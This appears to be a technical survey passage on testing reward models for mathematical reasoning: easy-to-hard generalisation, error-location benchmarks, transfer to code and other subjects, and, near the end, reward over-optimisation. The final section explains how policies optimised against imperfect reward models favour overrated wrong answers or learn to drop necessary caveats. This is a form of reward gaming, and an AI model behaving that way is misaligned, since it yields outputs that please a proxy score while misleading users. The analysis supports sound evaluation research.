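MATH problems range in difficulty from level 1 to level 5. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained policies and reward models on levels 1 to 3 and tested them on all five. The models were built from Llemma, an open-weight mathematics model with 7 or 34 billion parameters. Weighting votes by the reward model's scores beat plain majority voting, by a larger margin on levels 4 and 5. The best 34-billion-parameter system solved 52.5% of the 500 test problems using 1,024 solutions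 per problem. Plain voting over 256 solutions reached at most 46.0%.

The 7-billion-parameter reward model also improved selection among the larger policy's solutions. The reward models generalised best in algebra and precalculus and worst in counting and probability.

However, levels 4 and 5 may not have been very unfamiliar. When Sun, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the small policy on solutions from all five levels, it solved 9.9% of the hard problems, compared with 12.2% when they used only the easy levels. With a second training set, the figures were 13.7% and 14.9%. Since leaving out the hard levels did not lower the policy's score, its base model may already have had most of the skills that training on them would have added, and the same could be true of the reward model.

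The paper also reports gains from reinforcement learning, but these are weak evidence about hard problems. The baseline policy trained on easy problems with final-answer rewards. Adding hard problems, scored only by a reward model trained on easy ones, raised accuracy on levels 4 and 5 from 14.1% to 14.9% with one dataset and from 15.3% to 16.0% with the other. The percentages imply that the test had 262 hard problems, so each gain amounts to two more problems solved. With an iterative form of DPO, adding the hard problems lowered accuracy from 16.0% to 10.7%, which is 14 fewer problems solved.

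The same design produced modest gains in programming. An outcome reward model trained on introductory tasks chose one of 16 programs for each harder task. With the larger policy, this raised accuracy on 300 interview-level tasks from 6.0% for a single answer to 10.7%, and increased the number of competition tasks solved from 1 to 3 out of 100.

Weighted voting can thus carry over from easier to harder levels of one dataset, but this split is no longer demanding for models that solve most MATH problems at the first attempt. Testing those models requires a harder set of problems for the upper level.

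### Locating the first error

*ProcessBench* changes both the difficulty and the writer. Its problems come from the test sets of GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, and twelve open-weight models wrote the solutions. The F1 score introduced earlier is the harmonic mean of a, the share of faulty solutions in which a model finds the exact position of the first error, and b, the share of correct solutions that it accepts:

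$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A model that accepts every solution has a = 0 and b = 1, so its F1 is 0, although the ordinary average would be 0.5. A model with a = 0.40 and b = 0.95 has an F1 of 0.56. A model with a = 0.95 and b = 0.40 has the same F1, but it finds nearly every error and rejects most correct solutions. a and b are therefore worth checking separately.

The table shows some of the original scores from December 2024. "Prompted" means a general model was instructed to find the first error, with no training as a reward model.

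| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| PRM800K-trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, prompted | 26.8 | 25.7 | 14.2 | 12.7 | 19.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
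| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Every model did worse on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K, but the drop was 50 points for Skywork's reward model and 11 for o1-mini. Part of Skywork's drop may come from the test procedure. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues had to convert its scores into verdicts, and they used the threshold that worked best on GSM8K, which may not suit harder problems.

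The reward model trained on PRM800K generalised better. It scored an F1 of 44.3 on Omni-MATH, although its training problems came only from MATH and a GPT-4 model wrote all its training solutions. Its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, scored only 12.7 when prompted. Some of the gain from training may come from learning to give usable verdicts, as happened with the small verifiers that Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned.

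Scores have since risen. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a larger version of the consensus-filtered reward model described earlier, reached 78.3 in 2025. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still found Qwen2.5-Math-PRM strongest overall, although the paper's own method beat it by 4.2% on MATH problems. The best generative verifier in the previous section reached 85.2. The poor results on harder problems in 2024 therefore reflected the reward models of the time, many of which had learned from rollout labels, rather than a limit on what training can achieve.

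### Open-ended problems and stronger writers

Pandit and colleagues built *Hard2Verify* from 80 problems set in ten olympiads and similar competitions since 2024. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 200 solutions, and 78.5% of these answer open-ended questions, so a memorised final answer is of little use. The experts failed any step that lacked justification or, as described above, depended on an earlier mistake.

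The table compares F1 on the two test sets. In the last column, each step is a separate yes-or-no question, and F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct steps and accuracy on wrong steps.

| Verifier | *ProcessBench*, first error | *Hard2Verify*, first error | *Hard2Verify*, every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 58.0 | 2.5 | 18.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 | 34.1 |
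| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 | 35.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, prompted | – | 60.6 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5, prompted | – | 69.7 | 85.8 |

The best reward model lost more than half its score. Pandit and colleagues call its 37.3 worse than random guessing, which they put at 50, but that baseline applies only to the last column, which measures how well a model classifies individual steps. A verifier that guessed at random which of nine or so steps contained the error would score about 10. The reward model is therefore well above chance at locating errors, but below chance at classifying every step.

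Weak verifiers failed by accepting too many wrong steps. The published averages imply that Llama 3.3 70B accepted 98% of correct steps but caught only 10% of wrong ones, while GPT-5 accepted 94% and caught 79%. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input, and Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight verifier, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

Scores also depended on which model had written the solution. All three frontier models were best at catching errors in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the models that wrote solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85% of those in GPT-5's.

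Pandit and colleagues also find that models verify a larger share of steps correctly than they write correctly, and they take this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. The comparison unfairly favours verification, because a verifier that accepts every step without checking agrees with the experts on exactly the correct steps, so its verification rate equals the writer's success rate.

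The drop from *ProcessBench* to *Hard2Verify* could have several causes, because the problems, writers, proof format and labelling rule all differ between the two. Still, it shows that a good score on short-answer problems is a poor guide to performance on proofs. *LeanPRM* tries to reduce this drop by using step labels grounded in Lean to train a verifier that reads only ordinary language. The 2025 scores are weak evidence about the frontier models of late 2026, but *Hard2Verify* remains useful for comparing them.

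### Why error detection and selection can disagree

A reward model can be good at finding errors and still choose badly among many solutions. Suppose only one of 64 solutions is right. A reward model that accepts it and locates the error in 90% of the wrong ones would have an F1 of 0.95. But it would also accept about six wrong solutions, and if it cannot rank the ones it accepts, it would choose the right one only 16% of the time.

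A reward model can also fail on *ProcessBench* but still help select correct solutions. Suppose it gives every step of a correct solution 0.4, and every step of a wrong solution 0.4 except the faulty third step, which gets 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, it marks step 1 as the first error in both solutions, so it fails on both in *ProcessBench*. Best-of-2 selection using the lowest step score still picks the correct solution, whose lowest score is 0.4 rather than 0.2.

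Sun, Yu and colleagues measured both abilities in three 7-billion-parameter reward models, using balanced sets on which guessing gives 50%. (The paper's table labels two rows as the outcome model, but its text makes clear that the second is the process model.)

| Training labels | Accuracy on steps | Accuracy on whole solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 64.3% | 71.7% |
| Steps | 80.4% | 63.5% |
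| Both | 79.8% | 74.4% |

The process reward model was 16 points better on steps and 8 points worse on whole solutions. The two models performed about equally well when the researchers used them to choose among solutions, and the model trained on both kinds of label beat them. This selection test also gives full credit for right answers reached by faulty reasoning.

A step-level test with naturally occurring mistakes is the better way to evaluate a reward model that will mark proofs or give feedback on errors. Best-of-N is better if the model will choose among finished solutions, provided that the test uses the intended policy and number of samples. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* also favours best-of-N over plain accuracy as a measure of practical value. Neither the step-level test nor best-of-N shows how the scores behave once a policy trains on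 them.

### A test plan

Someone judging a reward model for mathematics could proceed as follows:

1. Collect problems published after the base model's training data, at the training level and at a clearly harder one. Search the reward model's own training set for copies and rewordings.
2. Have a familiar policy and one from another model family solve all of them. Rewrite a sample of the solutions in another style and have a person check that the mathematics is unchanged. Report each group separately.
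3. For selection, score the reward model, majority voting and a single answer on the same solutions, and report pass@N as the upper limit. For error detection, report a and b as well as F1.
4. Run the untrained base model as a judge on the same cases, with more than one prompt and the same allowance for written reasoning.
5. Train the reward model more than once if the claim concerns a training method, since one run may be lucky.

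The base-model baseline has to be set up carefully because its score depends on the prompt. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step instead of the position of the first error, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 rose from 52.5 to 62.8, while Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6. More reasoning also raised gpt-oss-120B's F1 on single steps from 61.5 to 74.6. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* makes this comparison well by using the same base model and prompt template for the judge and the trained reward model, so the gain of up to 15 points on *ProcessBench* reflects the training. The trained reward model also beats majority voting by up to 6.9 points.

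The number of problems needed depends on how often the two methods disagree. Let d be the share of problems on which exactly one of them is right, and δ the true difference in accuracy. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a test on shared problems needs roughly

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}$$

For a difference of two points, δ is 0.02.

| Share of problems where exactly one method is right | Problems needed |
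|---|---|
| 5% | 980 |
| 10% | 1,960 |
| 20% | 3,920 |

A pilot run can estimate d. If the two methods were tested on separate problems and had accuracies of 70% and 72%, the test would need about 8,100 problems per method, so testing both on the same problems greatly reduces the number needed. With the 500 held-out MATH problems, the test can reliably detect a difference of about four points if d is 10%, but many reported gains from new training objectives are smaller than that.

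The same totals apply to F1 if half the solutions are faulty and the two accuracies are similar. The 3,400 cases in *ProcessBench* are therefore about enough to detect a two-point gap between models that make many of the same mistakes. The 200 solutions in *Hard2Verify* are too few, since an F1 near 70 on that set has a standard error of at least three points. Counting its 1,860 steps as separate cases would overstate the precision, because results for steps from the same solution tend to be correlated.

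## Testing transfer to code and other subjects

The tests in the previous section changed the problems, their difficulty or the policy, but stayed almost entirely within mathematics. A test of transfer changes the subject, so the reward model has to score a kind of problem that was not in its training data. Code is the closest subject to mathematics, since a program, like a mathematical solution, is usually either right or wrong.

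### From mathematics to code

In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two process reward models from Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose language model. One learned from mathematics steps in PRM800K and the *Math-Shepherd* data, filtered to keep cases where several language models agreed on where the error was. The other learned from step-by-step solutions to programming problems. Each then chose among programs written by three policies. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with the smallest policy, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add stricter tests to HumanEval and MBPP, and BigCodeBench sets tasks that use many software libraries.

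| Selection | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 72.2 | 14.2 | 49.0 |
| Majority voting | 81.5 | 73.7 | 15.6 | 50.7 |
| Trained on mathematics | 86.0 | 77.3 | 22.6 | 54.2 |
| Trained on code | 84.2 | 78.6 | 18.7 | 52.3 |

Across the three policies and four test sets, the mathematics-trained model did better in 8 of 12 comparisons, worse in 2 and equally well in 2. Most of the gaps are small; on HumanEval+ in the table, the gap is three problems out of 164. With the strongest policy, QwQ-32B-Preview, both reward models beat voting by only about a point on average, and on BigCodeBench neither improved on a single answer taken without selection.

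These results don't show that training on code is unnecessary. A language model supplied the code labels, and if they were noisier than the filtered mathematics labels, the comparison favours mathematics. The experiment also has no baseline in which the 72-billion-parameter model judges the programs without further training. That model had already learned a great deal about code, so training on mathematics steps may only have taught it to give usable scores.

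Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that the two reward models give high scores to the same patterns of reasoning. They compare answers by how strongly each one depends on each weight of a reference model. The similarity between mathematics and code answers rose from 26.75 before selection to 30.95 when only the answers each reward model scored highest were kept. In one example, answers that go back and rethink earlier work score higher. This could be a preference for correct reasoning or just for a certain style, and the similarity measure doesn't distinguish between them.

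Other evidence on the direction of transfer is mixed. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to choose among candidate solutions. Training on mathematics also improved its choice of programs, but training on code did little for mathematics. The paper attributes this to unit tests, which give a noisier training signal than answer checks, and to the range of factors involved in judging code, such as edge cases and running time. In *CodeScaler* (2026), however, a reward model trained only on code scored 79.9% on the mathematics part of *RM-Bench*, compared with 75.0% for the general-purpose SkyworkRM-8B. Its lead on code was smaller, at 76.9% to 73.6%.

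### From mathematics to law and history

*VersaPRM* tests reward models on subjects further from mathematics than code is, such as law and history. It uses MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level questions in 14 subjects, each with up to ten answer options. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated the solutions to 2,063 of these questions. The table gives the accuracy of answers chosen by a vote among 16 solutions, weighted by each reward model's scores. The first two reward models were trained only on PRM800K.

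| Subjects | Plain voting | Qwen, mathematics only | Llama, mathematics only | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | 67.2% | 65.4% | 68.9% |
| Chemistry, physics, engineering, computer science | 56.8% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 61.2% |
| The other nine | 56.7% | 57.1% | 57.6% | 60.0% |
| Law alone | 35.9% | 36.3% | 36.9% | 43.9% |
| History alone | 49.2% | 49.4% | 49.9% | 50.7% |

The mathematics-trained models helped with mathematics, a little with the sciences and hardly at all elsewhere. VersaPRM improved on voting by 3.3 points in the nine remaining subjects, so the other models' lack of gains there was not due to a limit of weighted voting. Results for single subjects are imprecise because each has at most 150 questions. VersaPRM's gain in law, for example, amounts to 11 or 12 questions.

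VersaPRM is the Llama model from the table, trained further on 84,098 solutions to 5,750 other MMLU-Pro questions from all 14 subjects. Its results show that a modest amount of data can correct much of a mathematics-trained model's weakness in other subjects, but they are not evidence of transfer to new subjects, because the training data covered all 14.

The variety of this data matters as well as its amount. A model trained on a random sample from all subjects did better than one trained on an equally large sample of mathematics questions, and was slightly better even on mathematics. Prior training on PRM800K helped with mathematics but made little difference in other subjects. Replacing the Llama base with Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised in mathematics, made the results worse, which the paper attributes to Qwen2.5-Math's weaker general knowledge.

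Llama 3.1 70B Instruct produced the labels by looking for the first bad step in each solution, with the correct answer included in its prompt. The researchers checked 90 of its judgements by hand and estimated that about 75% of the solutions had correct labels. When they removed the answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the prompt, agreement on the solutions it had originally called correct fell from 83% to 7%. Because its labels depend this much on the prompt, the model may be labelling many steps by whether they lead to the known answer.

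### Four kinds of reward model in 14 subjects

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough comparison, in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, using the same MMLU-Pro data. They trained outcome and process reward models, each in two forms: a scalar model, which outputs only a number, and a generative verifier. Within each experiment, all four types started from the same base model.

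The four models were first trained on PRM800K and tested on mathematics, where the usual ranking held. The scalar process model beat the scalar outcome model, and both generative verifiers beat both scalar models. With a 1.5-billion-parameter base, the scalar outcome model did worse than majority voting.

Training on all 14 subjects changed the ranking. The table shows best-of-N accuracy on MMLU-Pro, with averages over five policies.

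| Reward model | SmolLM3 3B, best of 16 | Llama 8B, best of 16 | Llama 70B, best of 16 | Average, best of 4 | Average, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 48.4% | 57.5% | 72.0% | 56.4% | 59.1% |
| Scalar outcome | 61.1% | 64.9% | 72.2% | 62.5% | 65.6% |
| Scalar process | 60.3% | 64.9% | 72.6% | 62.1% | 65.4% |
| Generative outcome | 65.3% | 70.0% | 76.0% | 64.2% | 69.2% |
| Generative process | 59.7% | 64.3% | 73.8% | 60.9% | 65.5% |

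The generative outcome verifier performed best with every policy, and the scalar process model lost its advantage over the scalar outcome model. The generative process verifier trailed the scalar models with 4 samples but had caught up on average with 16, so Lee, Lee and colleagues' description of it as uncompetitive is fair only for 4 samples.

The two experiments differed in their step labels as well as their subjects. Humans labelled the mathematics steps, while the language model labelled the MMLU-Pro steps. Judged on whole solutions, about a quarter of the model's labels may be wrong. The outcome models avoided this problem because they learned from known answers. The reversal therefore shows that step labels of this quality add little, but not whether good step labels would help in law or medicine.

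Lee, Lee and colleagues also applied the trained models to other datasets. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, the generative outcome verifier again did best. On medical and legal exams, both generative verifiers clearly beat the scalar models. The exam results cover only two policies because selecting among the other policies' solutions did badly even compared with random guessing.

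Another experiment trained and tested each model on one subject at a time. Both scalar models did much worse than when trained on all 14 subjects, while the generative verifiers lost little and sometimes improved. The scalar models benefit from examples in other subjects, though part of that benefit may come from having more data. Generative verifiers seem to rely more on their base models. With ten assessments per solution, the generative outcome verifier took 0.057 seconds per solution, over 100 times as long as a scalar model.

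### Right answers that follow a wrong step

Lee, Lee and colleagues attribute the weakness of process models partly to how they treat mistakes. Training that stops at the first wrong step teaches the model that a solution with an error has failed, even though reasoning models often correct their errors.

In *ProcessBench*, 15.3% of the solutions contain a wrong step but end with the right answer. Process models were particularly bad at predicting that these answers were right. With a larger base model, outcome models got better at this but process models got worse, perhaps because the larger process models had learned the first-error rule more thoroughly.

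An outcome model could do well on these solutions by memorising answers. To check, the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions and kept the final step unchanged. The outcome models performed much worse, so they do use the reasoning.

Accepting all these solutions is less clearly desirable. The *ProcessBench* labels show that a solution has a wrong step and a right answer, but not whether the writer corrected the mistake or got lucky. A reward model for marking proofs should reject solutions that reach the right answer by luck.

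### How errors build up with length

Longer solutions give a process model more chances to reject a correct step. If it rejects 2% of correct steps, and these errors are independent, a correct 10-step solution passes 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰) and a correct 50-step solution only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰).

Lee, Lee and colleagues prove a related result for models that multiply their step scores. Let δ_t be the error in the logarithm of the score for step t. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the error for the whole solution is the sum of the step errors, and over T steps

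$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t\Big)^2\Big]\;\ge\;(\sigma^2-2k\rho)\,T$$

The theorem assumes that the random part of the step errors has an average variance of at least σ², that errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated, and that nearby errors have a covariance of at least −ρ. The proof expands the variance of the summed errors. The T individual variances contribute at least σ²T. At most kT pairs of steps are close enough to be correlated, and each lowers the total by at most 2ρ. Any consistent bias in the scores only adds to the squared error.

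With σ = 0.1 and uncorrelated errors, the typical error in the logarithm of the product is at least 0.32 for a 10-step solution and 0.71 for a 50-step solution. The product is then typically wrong by a factor of about 1.4 for 10 steps and 2 for 50. For a generative process verifier, the randomness of each written assessment adds a further term to σ².

The matching theorem for outcome models gives an upper limit on the error that does not grow with length. But it assumes that the variance of an outcome model's error has a limit independent of length, so the contrast between the two kinds of model partly follows from this assumption. The theorems also concern products, whereas the experiments scored a solution by its lowest step score.

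The measurements partly support the theory. On MMLU-Pro, both process models got worse at judging whole solutions as the number of steps grew, considerably more so than the outcome models. Across subjects, the correlation between the average number of steps and the gain over majority voting was −0.61 for the generative process verifier, −0.06 for the scalar process model, and 0.32 and 0.40 for the outcome models. With 14 subjects, any correlation between about −0.53 and 0.53 could easily be chance, so only the −0.61 is real evidence.

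### Noisy labels and missing long solutions

Lee, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the step labels in PRM800K to test the effect of incorrect labels. The scalar process model was very sensitive to these errors, while the generative process verifier was robust to them.

The generative verifier seems to have a different problem, caused by filtering its training data. As in the work of Khalifa and colleagues, an assessment's verdicts have to match the step labels, so the filter removes more assessments of long solutions, where there are more chances for a mismatch. The filter kept 28% of the assessments for the process verifier, compared with 51% for the outcome verifier, which only has to match one label. In engineering, where solutions are long, it kept 13.5%.

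The researchers measured the resulting shift with the Wasserstein distance, here the average number of steps by which one set of solution lengths must move to match another. The distance from the test solutions was 0.2 steps before filtering, 0.5 for the outcome verifier's data and 3.1 for the process verifier's. Gains from the process verifier tended to be smaller in subjects with a larger shift (a correlation of −0.63).

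However, attempts to fix the two problems had little effect. New step labels from a stronger model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, raised the scalar process model's best-of-16 accuracy from 65.6% to 66.6%. A more lenient filter reduced the length shift by a third, to 2.0 steps, but the generative process verifier improved only from 64.3% to 64.8%. In the same runs, the generative outcome verifier reached 70.0%. Either the fixes were too small or something else accounts for most of the gap.

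### From formal logic to ordinary language

Because labels outside mathematics are so noisy, one option is to train on tasks where a program can label every step exactly, and hope that the skill carries over. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call their version FoVer in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*. They labelled 40,000 steps, half from logic problems checked by the solver Z3 and half from formal proofs about answers to grade-school word problems, checked by the proof assistant Isabelle.

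For the logic steps, suppose the premises are "A implies B", "B implies C" and A. A solution first infers B from "A implies B" and A. Z3 searches for truth values that make both premises true and B false, finds none, and labels the step correct. The next step infers C from B and "A implies B". Z3 finds a counterexample, with B true and C false, so it labels the step wrong, even though C follows from the full set of premises.

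Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on these labels and compared each with its untrained version. The experiment on code lacks this baseline. On *ProcessBench*, they measured the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (the AUROC). Training raised the AUROC from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen. The gain was as large on Omni-MATH as on easier problems, although the training proofs were at grade-school level.

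Selection improved much less. The table gives average accuracy when each model chose among seven solutions.

| Test | Llama, untrained | Llama, FoVer | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, FoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 53.0% | 54.7% | 64.8% | 66.2% |
| Logic in ordinary language | 48.9% | 50.6% | 54.2% | 56.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 47.8% | 55.6% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Knowledge questions without mathematics | 56.8% | 54.8% | 58.0% | 60.4% |
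| Puzzles about times, moving objects and sorting | 74.0% | 80.0% | 69.7% | 70.7% |

Better step scores change the chosen answer only when the old scores ranked a wrong solution first and at least one of the seven solutions is right. AUROC also compares steps from different problems, which is unnecessary when choosing among solutions to the same problem.

The last three rows test transfer to unlike tasks, and only Llama made clear gains there. None of Qwen's differences on those tasks was statistically significant. Two other Llama-based reward models, trained on rollout labels for mathematics, also improved on the untrained model at judging whether one sentence follows from another, though by less (to 50.8% and 52.2%). Some of the benefit may therefore come from step-level training of any kind. A quarter of the FoVer data worked about as well as all of it, and the newer Qwen3 4B gained only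 0.7 points on average over five tests. These results fit the view that the training mainly helps a weak judge use abilities it already has.

Exact labels can also make a reward model too strict. One solution rounded 245/45 to 5.44 in an intermediate step without harming the answer. The trained Llama model lowered its score for that step from 1.00 to 0.68.

*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) found weaker transfer from synthetic symbolic problems. Training on 20,000 examples raised *ProcessBench* F1 from 4.1 to 19.2, far below the 56.5 of the PRM800K-trained model described earlier. F1 is a stricter measure than AUROC because the model has to locate the first error. The training data also contained no mathematics, whereas half of FoVer's did.

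### What VeriBound guarantees

Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, try to explain FoVer's results with a bound on the error R_test on new tasks. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R_{\text{test}}\;\le\;\hat R+\Delta+D+2DL+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(4\sqrt m/\delta)}{2m}}+2\mathfrak{R}_m$$

R̂ is the error on m training steps, and Δ is the share of wrong labels. D is the total variation distance between the distributions of training and test steps, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of steps. L measures how sharply the model's score can change with its input. P and Q are distributions over models before and after training. The last two terms depend on how flexible the model is and shrink as m grows.

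More data does not reduce the terms with D. If D is 0.2, L is 1 and 1% of the labels are wrong, these terms and Δ add 0.61 to the training error however many steps Z3 labels. For FoVer, D is close to 1 because formal notation and ordinary English are so easy to tell apart. The bound then guarantees nothing, since the error can never exceed 1. The bound also assumes that the same step would get the same label in both settings, which the rounding example contradicts.

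The numbers reported in *VeriBound* don't match the formula either. For D = 0.30 the paper gives a bound of 0.252, but the formula's right-hand side can't be smaller than D.

A second theorem limits the error of best-of-K selection, using only the step error rate ε and the share p of solutions that are right:

$$\epsilon_{\text{BoK}}\le(1-p)^K+K\epsilon(1-p)^{K-1}+\tbinom{K}{2}\epsilon^2$$

The formula has no term for solution length, and a simple example shows that it cannot hold in general. Suppose every solution has 50 steps, and half the solutions are wrong because of a single bad step. A reward model that approves every step is wrong about only 1% of steps, so for K = 5 the theorem puts wrong selections at 3.5% at most. But this model gives every solution the same score, so selection is random and wrong half the time. FoVer's transfer therefore remains an experimental finding without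 a theory to explain it.

### Training on coherence between steps

Another approach changes what the step label means. *ContextPRM* (2025) trains a reward model to judge whether each step follows sensibly from the one before, in the hope that this skill depends less on the subject. The model sees only the question, the previous step and the current step. GPT-4o mini relabelled the VersaPRM solutions for this training, and in 43% of them it either placed the first error earlier than the original labels did or found an error in a solution originally labelled as having none.

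ContextPRM, which starts from the same Llama model as VersaPRM, improved on majority voting by 6.5 points in the nine subjects furthest from mathematics. The ContextPRM paper reports a 2.2-point gain for VersaPRM there, while the VersaPRM paper reports 3.3 points with 16 solutions. In mathematics, ContextPRM did 2.2% worse than VersaPRM. Using only ContextPRM's new labels or only its shorter input improved on VersaPRM by about 1% in the nine subjects, while using both improved on it by 4.3%.

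The researchers also trained on one subject at a time and tested on all of them, which is a better test of transfer. Training on psychology gave an average gain of 3.6 points over voting, philosophy 3.4, physics 1.7 and history 1.2. They conclude that subjects rich in logic transfer better than those rich in facts. History also had the fewest training questions, at 81, but the amount of data does not fully explain the pattern, since philosophy gave a larger gain with 199 questions than physics did with 500.

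Still, ContextPRM's scores reflect more than coherence. Under its labelling rules, a factual error makes a step bad, and every step after the first bad one is labelled wrong, however coherent it is. One of the paper's successful examples is a solution that wrongly claims the body needs biotin, rather than riboflavin, to break down fatty acids by beta-oxidation. ContextPRM gave that step 0.01 and VersaPRM gave it 0.98. The claim is coherent, so rejecting it requires some knowledge of biochemistry.

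### What seems to transfer

The ability to check a calculation or a short deduction seems to carry over from mathematics to physics and chemistry, and from formal proofs to ordinary mathematical prose. Models trained on mathematics can also choose well among programs, but nobody has yet separated the effect of that training from the coding ability a large base model already has.

Knowledge of a subject does not transfer in this way. A reward model can't learn from algebra that a legal rule has an exception, so it has to get such facts from its base model or from training examples in that subject. This would explain why mathematics-trained models add little in law and history, and why a mathematics specialist made a poor base for VersaPRM.

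What a model treats as an error also depends on its training data. A model trained on formal proofs may mark harmless rounding as an error, and one trained to stop at the first mistake may reject a solution that later corrects itself. For a new subject, it is therefore worth collecting a few hundred questions with known answers, even if step labels cannot be obtained. On current evidence, a generative outcome verifier makes the best use of these questions where the compute it needs is acceptable.

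## Measuring over-optimisation

The tests in the last two sections evaluate a reward model on solutions collected beforehand. Training a policy on the reward model's scores, or searching for the highest score, favours high-scoring solutions, including the wrong ones that the reward model overrates most. An error too rare to show up in a held-out test can therefore dominate the result.

Suppose 5% of a policy's solutions to a problem are right, and a reward model scores them 0.90. Another 0.1% are wrong but have some feature that earns them 0.99. The rest are wrong and score 0.10. The reward model ranks a random right solution above a random wrong one 99.9% of the time. The table shows the results of best-of-N selection with the same scores.

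| Samples | Average score of the chosen solution | Chosen solution is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 5% |
| 16 | 0.56 | 55% |
| 100 | 0.90 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 37% |

The accuracy is 0.999^N − 0.949^N, the chance that the samples include at least one right solution and no overrated one. The average score still rises between 100 and 1,000 samples, but by 1,000 most of the chosen solutions are wrong. Training a policy has the same effect. By the formula for the optimal policy in the first section, 95% of the policy's solutions would be right with β = 0.1, but only 0.6% with β = 0.01.

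An average test score can also hide a weakness confined to one kind of error. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general-purpose reward models on pairs of answers, mostly to legal and general questions. One answer in each pair was good, and the other looked similar but had a specific flaw. The models preferred the good answer in 67.5 to 84.1% of pairs on average. One of them, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, scored 74% overall and 100% in one category, but only 21% when the flawed answer left out necessary caveats. A policy trained on its scores would probably learn to leave out such caveats too. Similarly, in mathematics, Starling-RM-34B did well on RewardBench but worse than chance at choosing MATH solutions.

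### The gold-and-proxy experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels to trace the whole rise and fall of true quality would have been too expensive, so the team used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised a policy's answers against each proxy, and recorded how the gold score changed.

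For best-of-N, the gain in gold score over the starting policy followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

KL is the divergence from the starting policy, α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β (not the penalty strength used earlier) sets how fast over-optimisation cancels the gain.

The divergence depends only on N. Rank every solution the policy might write by its proxy score, and let u be the fraction of solutions that score lower than a given one. For a single sample, u is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. For the best of N, its density is N u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this density when u is drawn from it:

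$$\mathrm{KL}=\log N+(N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

The last step holds because log u averages −1/N for the best of N samples. With N = 16, the divergence is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84, so d is 1.36. The formula assumes that no two solutions have the same score.

R peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a divergence of 4, which takes about 147 samples and gives a gain of 1. Sixteen samples already give a gain of 0.90. The gain falls to 0.66 at 60,000 samples and reaches zero at about 24 million. Best-of-N therefore over-optimises slowly, because each further unit of divergence takes nearly three times as many samples.

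Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then ran best-of-N with up to 60,000 and found that the prediction held. For reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d) fitted better. This curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Reinforcement learning also used much more divergence than best-of-N for the same change in gold score, so a divergence that was safe with one method is a poor guide to what is safe with another.

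Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it performed better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

### Why the true score falls

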